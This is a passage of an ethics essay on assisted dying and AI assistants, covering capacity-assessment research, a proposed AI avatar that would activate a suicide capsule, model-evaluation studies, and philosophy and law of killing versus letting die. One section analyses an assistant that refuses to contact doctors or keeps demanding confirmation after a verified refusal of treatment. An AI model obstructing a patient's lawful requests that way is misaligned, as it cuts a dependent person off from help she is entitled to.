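Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line. Of 585 patients admitted during the study, 168 were well enough and agreed to take part. The median change was under 10 millimetres, whether the ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But patients' largest changes averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours, 36 over 24 hours, 49 over a week and 68 over 30 days. So on most days a doctor would have found a patient feeling much as before, but could have visited on a day when the patient felt very differently. The main predictors of will to live were depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being, and their importance shifted over time.

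A more recent study found that the will to live changed less, at least over a month. Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, had 107 patients in Portugal and Spain rate their will to live every day for 30 days, and fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings. About three quarters of the lines were roughly flat, mostly at a high level. The will to live declined in 23 patients (22 percent) and rose in three (3 percent), which suggests that time alone seldom restores it. A straight line smooths out daily swings, so the mostly flat lines are compatible with what Chochinov and colleagues found.

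Neither study asked about wanting to die, and a person can have little will to live without wishing for death, let alone requesting it. *Prevalence, course and associations of desire for hastened death*, by Price, Lee and colleagues, measured something closer to a wish to die. They interviewed 300 patients newly referred to a London hospice, and 33 of them (11 percent) expressed a desire for hastened death, which was more serious or pervasive in 11. Four weeks later, 35 percent of the patients who had expressed the desire and could be interviewed again no longer did. Of the patients who had not wanted to die, 8 percent had begun to.

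These numbers are small, but they suggest that a four-week wait would screen out a sizeable minority of wishes to die. Some patients would also die or lose capacity before the wait ended. Anna might accept that risk if she has months left, but if she has only two weeks, a four-week wait would have the same effect as refusing her request.

### Depression

Dying people who are depressed want death much more often than those who are not. *Depression, Hopelessness, and Desire for Hastened Death in Terminally Ill Patients* (Breitbart, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2000) surveyed 92 cancer patients in a New York palliative care hospital. According to Wilson Jones's summary of the results, 47 percent of those with major depression had a high desire for hastened death, compared with 12 percent of the others. Hopelessness also strongly predicted this desire, but pain intensity was not significantly associated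 with it.

Wilson Jones adds that all of her patients who at first wanted their lives to end stopped wanting to hasten death once they had proper support. She doesn't claim this will always happen. She works in a country where no doctor may lawfully grant such a wish, so her patients are not a sample of people who apply for an assisted death.

In *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying*, Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha (2008) interviewed 58 Oregonians who had asked a doctor for help to die or had contacted an advocacy group about it. A psychiatrist who didn't know which patients had made such a request reviewed recordings of the diagnostic interviews. Fifteen of the 58 met the researchers' criteria for depression. By the end of the study 42 had died, including 18 whose requests doctors had granted. Three of those 18 had been depressed when interviewed,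 and all three died under the Oregon law within two months. None of the three had seen a mental health professional before taking part in the study.

One in six is a worrying proportion, but it is based on three people, and only 28 percent of the advocacy group's invited and eligible clients took part. The three cases also differ. One woman received treatment for her depression, and a psychiatrist recorded that it had gone into remission before she died. She still went ahead, so depression may not have been why she wanted to die, although she had told the researchers it somewhat influenced her. The other two said low mood had played no part in their decision, which could be true or could be a symptom of depression.

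A diagnosis of depression therefore doesn't settle whether a person has capacity. Somebody still has to judge whether the depression is impairing the person's decision. Ganzini and colleagues cite a survey of 321 Oregon psychiatrists in which only 6 percent were very confident that a single evaluation would show whether a disorder was impairing a patient's judgement. In the 2000 survey, 58 percent of forensic psychiatrists said that major depression should automatically make a person incompetent to make this decision. That rule would have protected any of the three whose judgement was impaired by depression, but it would also have overridden the wishes of any whose judgement was not.

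Clinical impressions are not a reliable substitute for standard depression questionnaires. *Physician-assisted suicide*, a literature review for UK doctors, quotes Dutch researchers who expected cancer patients requesting euthanasia to be less depressed than others, because those patients seemed to have thought things through and accepted their deaths. Using standard questionnaires, the researchers found that depressed patients were four times as likely as others to request it.

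### Why clinicians disagree

The case for a machine assessor begins with how much human assessors vary. Kupsch and colleagues report that many clinicians follow no standard procedure and that results can depend on who does the assessment. *Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Early-Stage Alzheimer Patients* describes the same problem in dementia, where the treating physician decides what counts as being able to consent. Edmund Howe, a physician and lawyer, argues that the assessor's own moral view can decide a marginal case. He cites a study in which forensic psychiatrists and psychologists judged hypothetical defendants' competence to stand trial and split almost evenly. Wilson Jones says that senior clinicians often reverse a junior doctor's finding that a patient has capacity.

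Better tools might help, but nobody has yet built one for this purpose. Kupsch and colleagues found 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment. Only six covered all four abilities and applied to the patient's actual decision. The team could examine five of these, and none suited requests for assisted suicide without adjustment. The instruments are generally designed for ill people choosing among treatments, so they may test appreciation by asking whether the patient accepts the diagnosis and believes the treatment could work. That test makes little sense for someone who has no treatment left to consider. One of the five, a Swiss form, also includes a reminder for assessors to examine their own values and conflicts of interest.

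There is no gold standard for checking an assessment of capacity. Developers of capacity instruments have mostly checked them against expert opinion, or against a short memory and orientation test that doesn't measure capacity at all. When two psychiatrists disagree about Anna, no further measurement will show which of them is right. Anyone who trains or tests a machine assessor will have the same problem, because the "correct" answers will be other people's judgements.

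MacIntyre and colleagues think that AI could still be useful. They suggest that because human assessment is so unreliable, a tool wouldn't need to be very accurate to be good enough. Software might detect that a patient failed an assessment because a doctor explained things badly, which is a common and fixable cause. It might also flag bias, since doctors request capacity assessments disproportionately for patients from minorities. But a model that learns from biased assessments will reproduce their bias, often in a way that nobody can trace. MacIntyre and colleagues also regard the interview as an intervention that affects the patient and the rest of their care. They favour AI as a screening tool and a check on doctors, and think it is unlikely to replace doctors soon.

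### An avatar that would grant permission

Philip Nitschke, an Australian physician and campaigner, wants AI to replace the people who assess capacity. He founded Exit International, which promotes a right to die, and invented the Sarco, a capsule intended for assisted suicide. Proto.life's *Assisted Suicide, on Demand* (2022) reported that Exit was already developing an AI test of capacity. Farrant's *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* reports Nitschke's description, in January 2026, of how the test would work. The applicant would talk to an avatar, which would choose the subjects and then decide whether the applicant has capacity. If so, it would activate the capsule for 24 hours. An applicant who hadn't gone ahead by then would have to take the test again.

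Nitschke argues that psychiatrists don't measure anything consistent. He says he has seen the same patient get "four different answers" from three psychiatrists, and that they bring preconceived ideas with them. The survey of forensic psychiatrists partly supports him, since their ethical views were associated with the thresholds they wanted. But this variation doesn't show that an avatar would judge better. A program could treat everyone the same and make the same mistake every time. Its designers also have ethical views. Nitschke believes that any adult with capacity who wants to die is entitled to the means, whether or not they are ill, and someone with that belief would be setting the avatar's threshold.

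His position also makes the test more important than it is in most medical schemes. If an assessor in Canada or New York wrongly judged that a person had capacity, that person would still need a qualifying illness. In Nitschke's scheme capacity is the only condition, so the same mistake would give Ben access to the capsule.

The 24-hour window addresses a real problem, because capacity can change quickly and a finding from last month would tell us little about today. But its effect is nearly the opposite of a waiting period's. Oregon's 15-day wait gave a wish time to pass. The avatar would let a person act on the wish immediately, and someone who hesitated would lose permission after 24 hours, which might push an undecided person to use it. Chochinov and colleagues found that the average patient's will to live moved by a third of the scale at least once within 12 hours. Someone the avatar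 interviewed at the low point of such a swing could still have all four abilities intact.

Nitschke told Farrant that early versions of the avatar work, but nobody has independently validated them, so how often the avatar would pass someone who lacks capacity is unknown. The avatar played no part when a woman used the capsule in 2024. According to remarks by Nitschke that Futurism reported, a Dutch psychiatrist assessed her because the avatar wasn't yet working. Nitschke told Farrant that for now he hopes to run it alongside psychiatric reviews, but TechSpot understood him to mean that users of a planned version for couples wouldn't have to see a psychiatrist. With couples, one partner may be pressuring the other, and a capacity test can pass both even if neither is choosing freely.

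Farrant reports that critics fear such a system would interpret emotional distress as informed consent. Nitschke acknowledges that AI assessments have shown bias and says his team will do what it can to remove it. He also says he hasn't found a single psychiatrist who thought the idea was good.

### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested other systems on tasks that look similar to the avatar's. Spitale, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the role of AI in classifying, analyzing, and generating case reports*, used 72 English-language reports from the Dutch committees that review euthanasia cases. The committees had found that the doctor met the legal criteria in 56 cases and did not in 16. The researchers gave the reports to three models and asked whether the committee had approved.

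The simplest of the three models counted words and short phrases. It was the only one the researchers trained on the reports, and it got 93 percent right, but a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 78 percent. In all five of its mistakes, the model labelled a case as approved when the committee had rejected it. A general language model with no training on the reports got 88 percent and made the same kind of mistake six times. GPT-4, also without special training, got all 72 right, but only after the researchers changed the question. When they first asked whether "everyone" agreed that euthanasia was justified, it answered "no" for every contested case.

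GPT-4's perfect score shows that it could understand reports that already contained the answer. As Spitale and colleagues acknowledge, the committees write their reports after reaching a verdict, in order to defend it. The test also differs from an assessment of Anna because the committees judge whether a doctor acted properly, after the patient has died. Requests that doctors refused never reach the committees, so the reports include no examples of them. Spitale and colleagues were not trying to build an assessor, and they want people to keep making the decisions. They propose testing such models next on the raw facts of a case, before any committee has given its reasons, which would be much harder.

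*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) compared the recommendations of three language models with those of a hospital board in Turkey. Courts had sent 234 adults to the board, whose three specialists advised whether each person needed a guardian. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet anonymous summaries of the files, without the board's conclusions, along with the relevant articles of the civil code. The models agreed with the board in 79.5 to 86.3 percent of cases. Always recommending guardianship for mental disorder, the most common outcome, would have matched the board in 65.8 percent.

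The models did well on clear cases, agreeing with the board on more than nine in ten of the people who needed no guardian and a similar share of those who needed one because of a mental disorder. They did badly on a category that resembles Anna's. Turkish law lets people who can't manage their affairs because of old age, disability or serious illness ask for a guardian themselves. The board put 27 people in this category, and the models agreed in only 22 to 30 percent of those cases. They mostly recommended guardianship for mental disorder instead, which would have taken away more of the person's freedom than the board thought right. But the summaries left out the person's stated wish, so the models couldn't tell who had asked for a guardian.

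When the researchers repeated the test a month later, each model gave the same answer in 94 to 97 percent of cases. That is probably more consistent than a group of clinicians would be, but it also means the models would usually repeat any mistakes they made. None of the models interviewed anyone, and the decisions were about guardianship, not dying.

Other recent studies leave similar gaps. In work led by Germany's Central Institute of Mental Health, ten language models read transcripts of psychiatric interviews and identified symptoms about as accurately as 108 mostly young clinicians, according to idw's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* (2026). Somebody else had conducted the interviews and chosen the questions. Identifying a symptom is also easier than judging whether it impairs the decision, which the Oregon psychiatrists doubted they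 could do. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* gave language models and physicians 44 invented cases with yes-or-no answers. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain, distressed but fully oriented, refuses to go to hospital. A written case like this tests views about ethics, since neither the models nor the physicians could ask the man why he refused.

A machine assessor could at least pass a case to a human when it was unsure, but a model's rating of its own humility may be a poor guide to when that is necessary. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared models with experts on how much support people with these disorders should receive. The models rated their own intellectual humility much higher than the experts did, averaging 41 points against 29, and the models'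 self-ratings were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were.

### A thousand applicants

Suppose a test does work fairly well. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for an assisted death and 900 of them have capacity. The test passes 90 percent of those who have capacity and 20 percent of those who don't. It therefore correctly approves 810 people and wrongly refuses 90. It also wrongly approves 20 of the 100 people without capacity, so 2.4 percent of the 830 people it approves should have been refused.

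That rate, which may sound tolerable, depends heavily on who applies and how strict the test is. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Scenario | Wrongly refused | Wrongly approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 have capacity | 90 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Same applicants, stricter test (passes 70% of those with capacity and 5% of the rest) | 270 | 5 | 0.8% |
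| Same applicants, two independent assessors must both approve | 171 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Original test, but only 500 have capacity | 50 | 100 | 18.2% |
| Original test, but only 100 have capacity | 10 | 180 | 66.7% |

The last two rows matter most for a machine. People who reach a doctor's assessment for assisted dying have usually lived with a serious illness and gone through several earlier steps. If an app offered the same test to anyone thinking about death, many more of the applicants would be like Ben. Two in three approvals could then be wrong, even though the test would be as accurate as before.

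The row with two assessors shows why 73 percent of the forensic psychiatrists surveyed in 2000 wanted at least two independent examiners. With these figures, a second opinion prevents 16 of the 20 wrongful approvals. But the calculation assumes the assessors make mistakes independently, which two copies of one model would not do.

Both safeguards also increase the number of wrongful refusals. The stricter test prevents 15 wrongful approvals but adds 180 wrongful refusals, or 12 for each wrongful approval prevented. Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal. A person who is refused can ask again only if there is time, so this ratio may be too high for Anna but acceptable for people of Ben's age and health. Asking again also takes strength that a dying person may not have. *Early experiences of the End of Life Choice Act 2019* reports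 that practitioners in New Zealand's scheme already think its criteria are too strict. One of them spoke of "a lot of hoops for sick patients to jump through."

Whoever runs the test will also learn about wrongful refusals much more easily than wrongful approvals. People who are wrongly refused are still alive, at least for a while, and can complain, appeal or ask another assessor. An approved person dies whether the approval was right or wrong, and nothing about the death shows which it was. Relatives may object, but they may not know the person's state of mind on the day of the test. A developer who revised the software in response to complaints would hear almost entirely about refusals and keep making the test more lenient, so wrongful approvals would rise while complaints fell.

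The best check available is to have someone independent assess applicants before they die, then see whom the scheme approves. Ganzini and colleagues did roughly this in Oregon and found that three of the 18 people whose requests doctors had granted were depressed. A machine assessor would need the same kind of audit, on a large scale and from the start, but the audit would still compare one fallible judgement with another. Developers could measure how often the test passes people who plainly lack capacity, such as patients with advanced dementia, but few of the difficult applicants would lack it so plainly. For the rest, nobody could confirm a figure like the 20 percent in the example.

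## Where does honouring a wish end and enabling harm begin?

Even if an assessor has correctly found Anna's wish valid, her assistant could respond in ways that range from leaving her alone to ending her life, and an argument that supports one response may not support another. Some responses simply honour her wish, but others would enable harm if they were made to a different person or on a different day. Enabling harm means making it possible or easier for a person to be harmed, including by their own act.

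### Six responses, and encouragement

The table lists the responses roughly as most doctors and lawmakers would rank them, by how much each would involve the assistant in Anna's death.

| Response | What the assistant would do | What would still have to happen before Anna died |
|---|---|---|
| Not interfering | Leave her free to talk to doctors, lawyers or anyone else about dying | Everything |
| Honouring a refusal of treatment | Stop the equipment she has refused, or get someone to stop it | Nothing further, if the equipment keeps her alive |
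| Explaining lawful options | Tell her what the law allows and what palliative care could do | An application, medical assessments and a final act |
| Helping with an application | Fill in forms and book appointments | Medical assessments and a final act |
| Supplying means | Provide what she would use | Her own final act |
| Carrying out the act | Perform the final act | Nothing further |

Hardly anyone objects to honouring a person's refusal of treatment, yet it can lead to death as surely as carrying out the act that kills them. If honouring a refusal is less objectionable, something other than closeness to death must explain why. Philosophers have mostly tried to explain this by the difference between killing and letting die, or by what the agent intends.

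Encouragement is not in the table because it shapes a wish instead of acting on one. An assistant could encourage Anna without doing anything the table lists, for example by agreeing that her life has become pointless or by bringing up death again after she had dropped the subject. Her consent might excuse help, since the helper can say that she waived her claim against them. It can't excuse encouragement in the same way, because the encouragement helped produce that consent.

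Explaining can become encouraging. It matters who raised the subject, and whether Anna would have heard the same explanation if she had been leaning towards living. Ben is at greater risk because his wish may not have settled. If a chatbot tells him that his despair makes sense, he may take the sympathy as agreement with his wish to die.

### Killing and letting die

In 1973 the American Medical Association condemned "mercy killing" but allowed doctors to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. Rachels (1975) attacked this policy in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*. He described a patient with incurable cancer who will die within days, is in pain that nobody can relieve and asks for an end to it. If the doctor only withholds treatment, the patient may suffer longer than if the doctor ended his life. The policy therefore favours the option with more suffering, even though the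 doctor withholds treatment to reduce it.

Rachels then tested the distinction between killing and letting die with two cases meant to differ in no other way. Smith and Jones will each inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds that his cousin has slipped, hit his head and begun to drown, so he stands and watches. Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He argued that most real killings are worse because of other factors, such as the killer's motive.

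The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* summarises one reply, from the philosopher Warren Quinn. He held that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and has little bearing on how bad an unjustified act is. The police can enter a home for reasons that wouldn't justify a neighbour doing so, but a police break-in without a good reason is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Killing could likewise need a stronger justification than letting die. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the difference.

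In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot explains where the difference might come from. A driver hurrying to save five people from the tide may drive past someone else who needs rescuing if the five would die were she to stop. But she may not run over a man who is trapped on the road, even to reach the five. Running him over would start a fatal sequence of events, whereas driving past someone in danger lets an existing one continue. Foot argues that starting the sequence violates a right against interference, while letting it continue breaches at most a duty to help, which other duties can more easily override. In the bathroom case, nothing overrides either duty, so Smith and Jones both act very badly.

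In *Euthanasia* (1977), Foot imagined a retreating army that has to abandon its wounded to starvation or a cruel enemy. If a wounded soldier demands to be left alive, his comrades have no right to kill him, even if death would be better for him. But they may have no duty to give him a drug that would prolong his life. So killing and letting die can differ morally even when the agent means well.

Foot's soldier wants to live, but when a person of sound mind asks to die, she thinks neither killing them nor letting them die violates their rights. Charity, meaning concern for the person's good, may still count against it, because the person might recover hope, might be wrong to think the disease incurable, or might want to die only to spare other people. Foot concludes that voluntary euthanasia is sometimes compatible with both justice and charity.

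This weakens a common use of Foot's argument. Burkett cites her point about the agent of harm to explain why a doctor might let Beatrice die but not end her life. But Beatrice has asked to die, and on Foot's account a valid request removes the right that made the difference between ending a life and letting someone die important. The distinction therefore matters mainly for people who haven't asked to die. It is a strong reason against an assistant ending Anna's life after mishearing her, but a much weaker one against acting on her valid request.

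The distinction between killing and letting die may also work differently for machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm has pointed out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, but reasons that depend on the agent's own point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences. People are sometimes permitted to let others die partly because constant rescue would take over their own lives. Since a chatbot has no such life to protect, it has less excuse than a human bystander for doing nothing when Ben is in danger, although it has no greater permission to kill.

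### Who may take the aid away?

Stopping Anna's equipment is hard to classify as either killing or letting die. Foot thought that turning off a respirator might count as "killing" in ordinary speech but was morally the same as allowing someone to die. McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), argued that the answer depends on whose aid is withdrawn. Suppose a firefighter sets up a net for someone jumping from a burning building, then moves it to catch five others. On McMahan's view, the firefighter lets the jumper die, whereas an enemy of the jumper who took the net away would be killing him.

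Roughly, withdrawing aid counts as letting someone die if the person withdrawing it also provided it, and the aid either still needs their effort or resources or hasn't begun to work. Someone acting on the provider's behalf counts as the provider.

Anna's assistant runs her equipment but presumably doesn't own it. If a hospital provides the equipment, McMahan's rule suggests that the assistant lets her die if it stops the equipment on the hospital's instructions, but kills her if it does so on its own initiative. Acting on Anna's refusal before the hospital has agreed also seems to be killing under this rule, even though the hospital has no right to continue once she has validly refused. If Anna bought the equipment herself, she is arguably the provider and the assistant acts for her. It would be odd for so much to depend on whether she bought or borrowed the equipment.

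Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, make a similar complaint. McMahan's view implies that a man who empties his aquarium lets his own fish die but kills a fish from the sea that has slipped in among them. They suspect that McMahan classes some withdrawals as letting die because he already thinks they are permissible. Experiments suggest that this is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which people's moral judgements affected whether they saw behaviour as doing harm or allowing it, including one study about the end of life.

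Persson and Savulescu argue that people let something happen only if it would have happened had they made no decision. On this view, switching off life support causes a death, even though the disease kills the patient, whereas failing to start life support lets the patient die. They don't think this difference matters morally.

Whether the assistant causes Anna's death or lets her die shouldn't matter. An engineer could set her equipment to run until the assistant stopped it, or to stop unless the assistant renewed it every morning. On Persson and Savulescu's definition, the assistant would cause her death if it switched off the first kind of equipment, but would let her die if it failed to renew the second. Whether she may die can't depend on which default the engineer chose. Foot made much the same point when she remarked that a respirator somebody had to turn on each morning would raise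 the same moral problems as an ordinary one.

Anna's right to refuse treatment is a better reason for refusal's place in the table, because she has that right whatever we call the act of stopping. Since the decision is hers, the assistant also may not stop the equipment without being asked, even if it could truthfully describe doing so as letting her die.

### What the agent intends

The doctrine of double effect draws the line at intention. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a traditional version with four conditions:

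1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Properly managed pain relief rarely hastens death, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The usual medical example, in which a doctor relieves a dying patient's pain while foreseeing that this will shorten the patient's life, therefore rests on a mistake. Doctors and families who make the same mistake may leave patients in pain.

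Kamm argues that even if pain relief did cause a death, the doctor would have killed the patient without intending to, much as a speeding driver can kill someone. Anyone who wants to permit such pain relief has to accept that some killing is permissible. The distinction between intending and foreseeing a death is therefore separate from the distinction between killing and letting die.

The doctrine of double effect fits Anna's case badly because it covers when people may cause a harm. If death would benefit her, as she believes, it may not be a harm. Timothy Quill, Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock also argued that applying the doctrine consistently would forbid palliative sedation when doctors also withdraw life-prolonging treatment, because doctors who do this often intend to hasten death. But medicine and the law generally accept the practice.

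Intention is still worth checking in a machine, and a simple test can help. Suppose Anna's equipment stops and she unexpectedly keeps breathing. An assistant that was only honouring her refusal has finished its task, but one that was aiming at her death would look for another way to cause it. Developers could test for this difference in a simulation without settling whether software really has intentions. An assistant that kept trying to end her life would be dangerous even if its first step had been permissible.

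### A liberty to die and a claim to help

The phrase "right to die" can refer to a liberty or a claim, and Foot explains the difference with parking spaces. A driver has a liberty to park in a public space, which means she does nothing wrong by parking there, but somebody else may take it first. If she owns a private space, she has a claim to it, and other people must keep out. Even then, nobody else normally has to clear the space for her if snow blocks it.

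Where suicide is not a crime, Anna has a legal liberty to end her life. That liberty alone doesn't oblige anyone to help her, or even to stay out of her way. Her right to refuse treatment, by contrast, is a claim, which others have a duty to respect. A claim to be helped to die would need some further basis.

A promise or a professional role could create a duty. Foot agreed with the legal scholar George Fletcher that a doctor's duties to a patient depend on normal medical practice, because that is what the patient can reasonably expect. Where assisted dying is lawful, a patient can reasonably expect a truthful answer about it, although the law generally lets individual doctors decline to take part.

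What Anna can expect of her assistant likewise depends on what its makers offered. If they sold it as a substitute for her hands and voice, she can reasonably expect it to phone anyone she chooses. But that doesn't mean they promised it would end her life, and in many places they couldn't legally have promised that.

### Complicity

People who refuse to help with an assisted death often say they don't want to be complicit in it. Goodin and Lepora (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. Other things being equal, a person is more complicit if their contribution is closer to the wrong, harder to reverse or repeated more often. Supplying the means for a wrongful death is therefore a more serious contribution to it than explaining the law.

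Being complicit is not the same as being to blame. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a reader's summary, gives their account of blame as a formula:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on acting voluntarily and on knowing both that one is contributing and that the act is wrong. A bank teller whom robbers force to hand over money is complicit in the robbery but bears no responsibility for it, and so no blame. Someone who is responsible and wants the wrong to happen can deserve considerable blame even for a small contribution, because the blame for wanting it doesn't depend on the contribution's size. This may be true of some people who encourage suicide.

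The formula can't show whether helping Anna would be wrong, because complicity requires a wrong to contribute to. If it is permissible for Anna to end her life, her helper isn't complicit, however large the contribution. Even a small contribution needs a defence if Velleman's Kantian argument is correct and ending her life is impermissible. Disputes about complicity in her death are therefore often about whether it would be wrong for her to end her life.

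Ben's case is different because despair may have distorted his judgement. If it has, he may not be responsible for what he does, and a person who knowingly gave him the means could hardly claim to have played only a secondary part in his choice and would be much closer to being the main wrongdoer.

If software can't act voluntarily or know that something is wrong, its score for blame is zero. Blame would then fall on the people who designed or deployed it. Their contribution to any one death might be remote, but the same design flaw could affect millions of conversations, and Goodin and Lepora take frequency into account.

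Complicity can also be the right choice. Lepora and Goodin (2015) accept that contributing to a wrong may be justified if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. A doctor who opposes assisted dying might agree to discuss it with Anna because she might otherwise never hear about a treatment that would make her want to live.

### When a refusal becomes an obstacle

Conscientious refusal means declining to take part in something lawful because one believes it is wrong. The bioethicist Dan Brock described a "conventional compromise" in which doctors who refuse should tell the patient that the service exists and refer them to someone willing to provide it, as long as this doesn't burden the patient unreasonably. Some objectors reply that a referral would make them complicit. In 2019 Ontario's Court of Appeal considered this objection and upheld a rule requiring objecting doctors to make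 an effective referral, including for assisted dying. A referral contributes to what follows, but the patient can still change course and another doctor still has to decide.

This compromise works only if the patient can reach somebody else. A patient whose doctor refuses can usually phone another, but Anna may need the assistant to make the call. If it declines to end her life, it leaves her no worse off than she would be without it. But if it won't contact a doctor, submit her application or pass on her refusal of treatment, it obstructs her by cutting her off from people who might help. This is especially true if the assistant has replaced human carers who would have done these things for her.

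Defenders of a larger role for machines can object that an able-bodied person doesn't need anyone's permission to use their own hands, so an assistant that won't perform the final act denies Anna something that other people have. The inequality is real, but her illness causes it. To remove it, the assistant would have to do something that nobody is obliged to do for anyone else, which is a much larger demand than passing on a message.

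Refusing to stop the equipment is harder to defend as conscientious refusal, because it means continuing treatment that Anna has rejected. The assistant can reasonably take time to check who spoke and to bring in a clinician, since a mistake would kill her. But if it keeps asking for confirmation after the clinician has verified her refusal, it is obstructing her.

An assistant's refusal would in most cases apply company policy, so it is also doubtful whose conscience it would express. When one doctor refuses, that doctor's patients have to go elsewhere, but one company's decision could affect everyone who uses its software. Companies therefore have a reason to refuse narrowly. For example, they could forbid their assistants to supply means or perform the act but still let them explain lawful options to a patient like Anna.

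### How three legal systems draw the line

In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New York could ban assisted suicide while letting patients refuse life support. Three doctors and three dying patients had argued that this treated similar people differently. An appeals court had agreed, calling the withdrawal of life support "nothing more nor less than assisted suicide". The Supreme Court distinguished the two by causation and intent. It reasoned that a patient who refuses treatment dies of the disease, whereas a patient who takes lethal medication dies of the medication. It added that a doctor who withdraws treatment may intend only to respect the patient's wishes, but a doctor who assists a suicide must intend the patient's death.

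Both arguments are open to philosophers' objections. The U.S. Supreme Court conceded that the line would not always be clear and that doctors' intentions might not differ in every case, but it needed to find only that the distinction was rational. Its more persuasive point, which the states had argued, was that the right to refuse treatment protects people from unwanted touching and so doesn't imply a general right to hasten death. The ruling allowed New York to keep its ban but didn't require it to.

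In England and Wales, the Suicide Act 1961 ended the crime of suicide but made it an offence to help someone else commit it. Under the current wording, a person commits the offence if they do something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide and intend it to do so, even if no one dies. Compassion is no defence, but prosecutors take it into account when they decide whether to bring a case.

Withdrawing treatment falls outside the offence. In 1993 the House of Lords allowed doctors to withdraw treatment from Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state, which it regarded as letting him die. Lord Goff added that an intruder who maliciously switched off a patient's life support would be in a different position from the doctor. This distinction resembles McMahan's rule. Persson and Savulescu object that the withdrawal caused Bland's death. If the judges had admitted this, they would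 have had to explain how it differed from unlawful killing.

Article 115 of the Swiss criminal code makes it a crime to incite or assist a suicide only if the motive is selfish. A daughter who helped her father die out of compassion could be guilty in England but not in Switzerland, and she would also have been guilty under the New York law of 1997. If she did it for her inheritance, she could be guilty in all three places.

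Each of these laws depends on the helper's state of mind. That test is hard to apply to software, so prosecutors would have to look at the people behind it. A company that never intended to assist a suicide might not be guilty of the English offence even if its chatbot had helped Ben a great deal. Swiss prosecutors would have to ask whether a company that charged for its service had a selfish motive.

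### The same words from Anna and Ben

If Anna and Ben both say "I want to die", suicide prevention gives a machine good reason to respond to them in the same way at first. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Suicide prevention and assisted dying* (2026) notes that suicide prevention in England and Wales does not exclude terminally ill people. If it did, someone would have to decide when the state should stop trying to keep a dying person alive, whether at diagnosis, six months before death or six days before. The article also cites researchers on life-and-death decisions who think it is clinically wrong to say that terminally ill people are definitely not suicidal. They say that clinicians use essentially the same tools to identify suicidal thoughts and a wish to hasten death, and should respond to both in the same way at first.

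The International Association for Suicide Prevention took a similar position in December 2025. It said that people who work in suicide prevention must offer the same quality of help to everyone who expresses a wish to die, whatever their circumstances, and should never treat some people as "better off dead". This is a strong objection to any chatbot that would comfort Ben but send Anna straight to an application form, because she could reasonably conclude that it valued her life less.

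Supporters of assisted dying can answer that Anna may have thought about this for months, and that treating every mention of it as an emergency would be disrespectful and could delay her until she is too ill to apply. Their objection is to a response that never moves beyond prevention. It doesn't justify skipping the opening questions about what has happened, whether she is in immediate danger and whether she wants to talk to someone. Mental Capacity Law and Policy concludes that where assisted dying is lawful, its tension with suicide prevention can be managed but not removed.

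Ben's answers should lead the chatbot to help him stay safe and reach another person. He isn't refusing any treatment, and no medical scheme would accept his application, so the responses that could honour a wish like Anna's don't apply to him. Giving him the means to kill himself would enable harm, and so would answering some questions that sound factual. Leaving him alone would also be a poor response. If his wish to die isn't truly voluntary, soft paternalism permits others to step in.

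If Anna's answers reveal untreated pain, or a fear of burdening her son, the assistant should help her with that. If they show a settled and informed wish, the assistant can explain her lawful options and help her apply, because doctors would still have to assess her and she could still change her mind. If she refuses treatment, it should pass the refusal on at once. Supplying the means or carrying out the act would remove those later checks, so a valid wish is far from enough to justify either.

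The difference in response depends on more than age and diagnosis. If Anna had never mentioned dying before and said these words late one night after a quarrel with her son, her assistant would have much the same reason as Ben's chatbot to keep her company and call someone.

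## How should a machine built to follow human preferences treat a request it cannot undo?

Anna's assistant would need a rule for distinguishing a settled wish from words spoken after a quarrel. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, usually starts from the idea that a machine should do what the person prefers. But "prefers" has at least three meanings, which can call for different responses to the same person.

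### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

A stated preference, such as an expressed wish to die, is what someone says they want. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from someone's choices. An informed preference is what someone would want if they knew more or had thought harder.

A machine that followed stated preferences would help Anna die as soon as she asked. Ben hasn't clearly asked for anything, so the machine would first have to interpret his words. If it took them literally, it would treat an expression of despair as an instruction to help him die.

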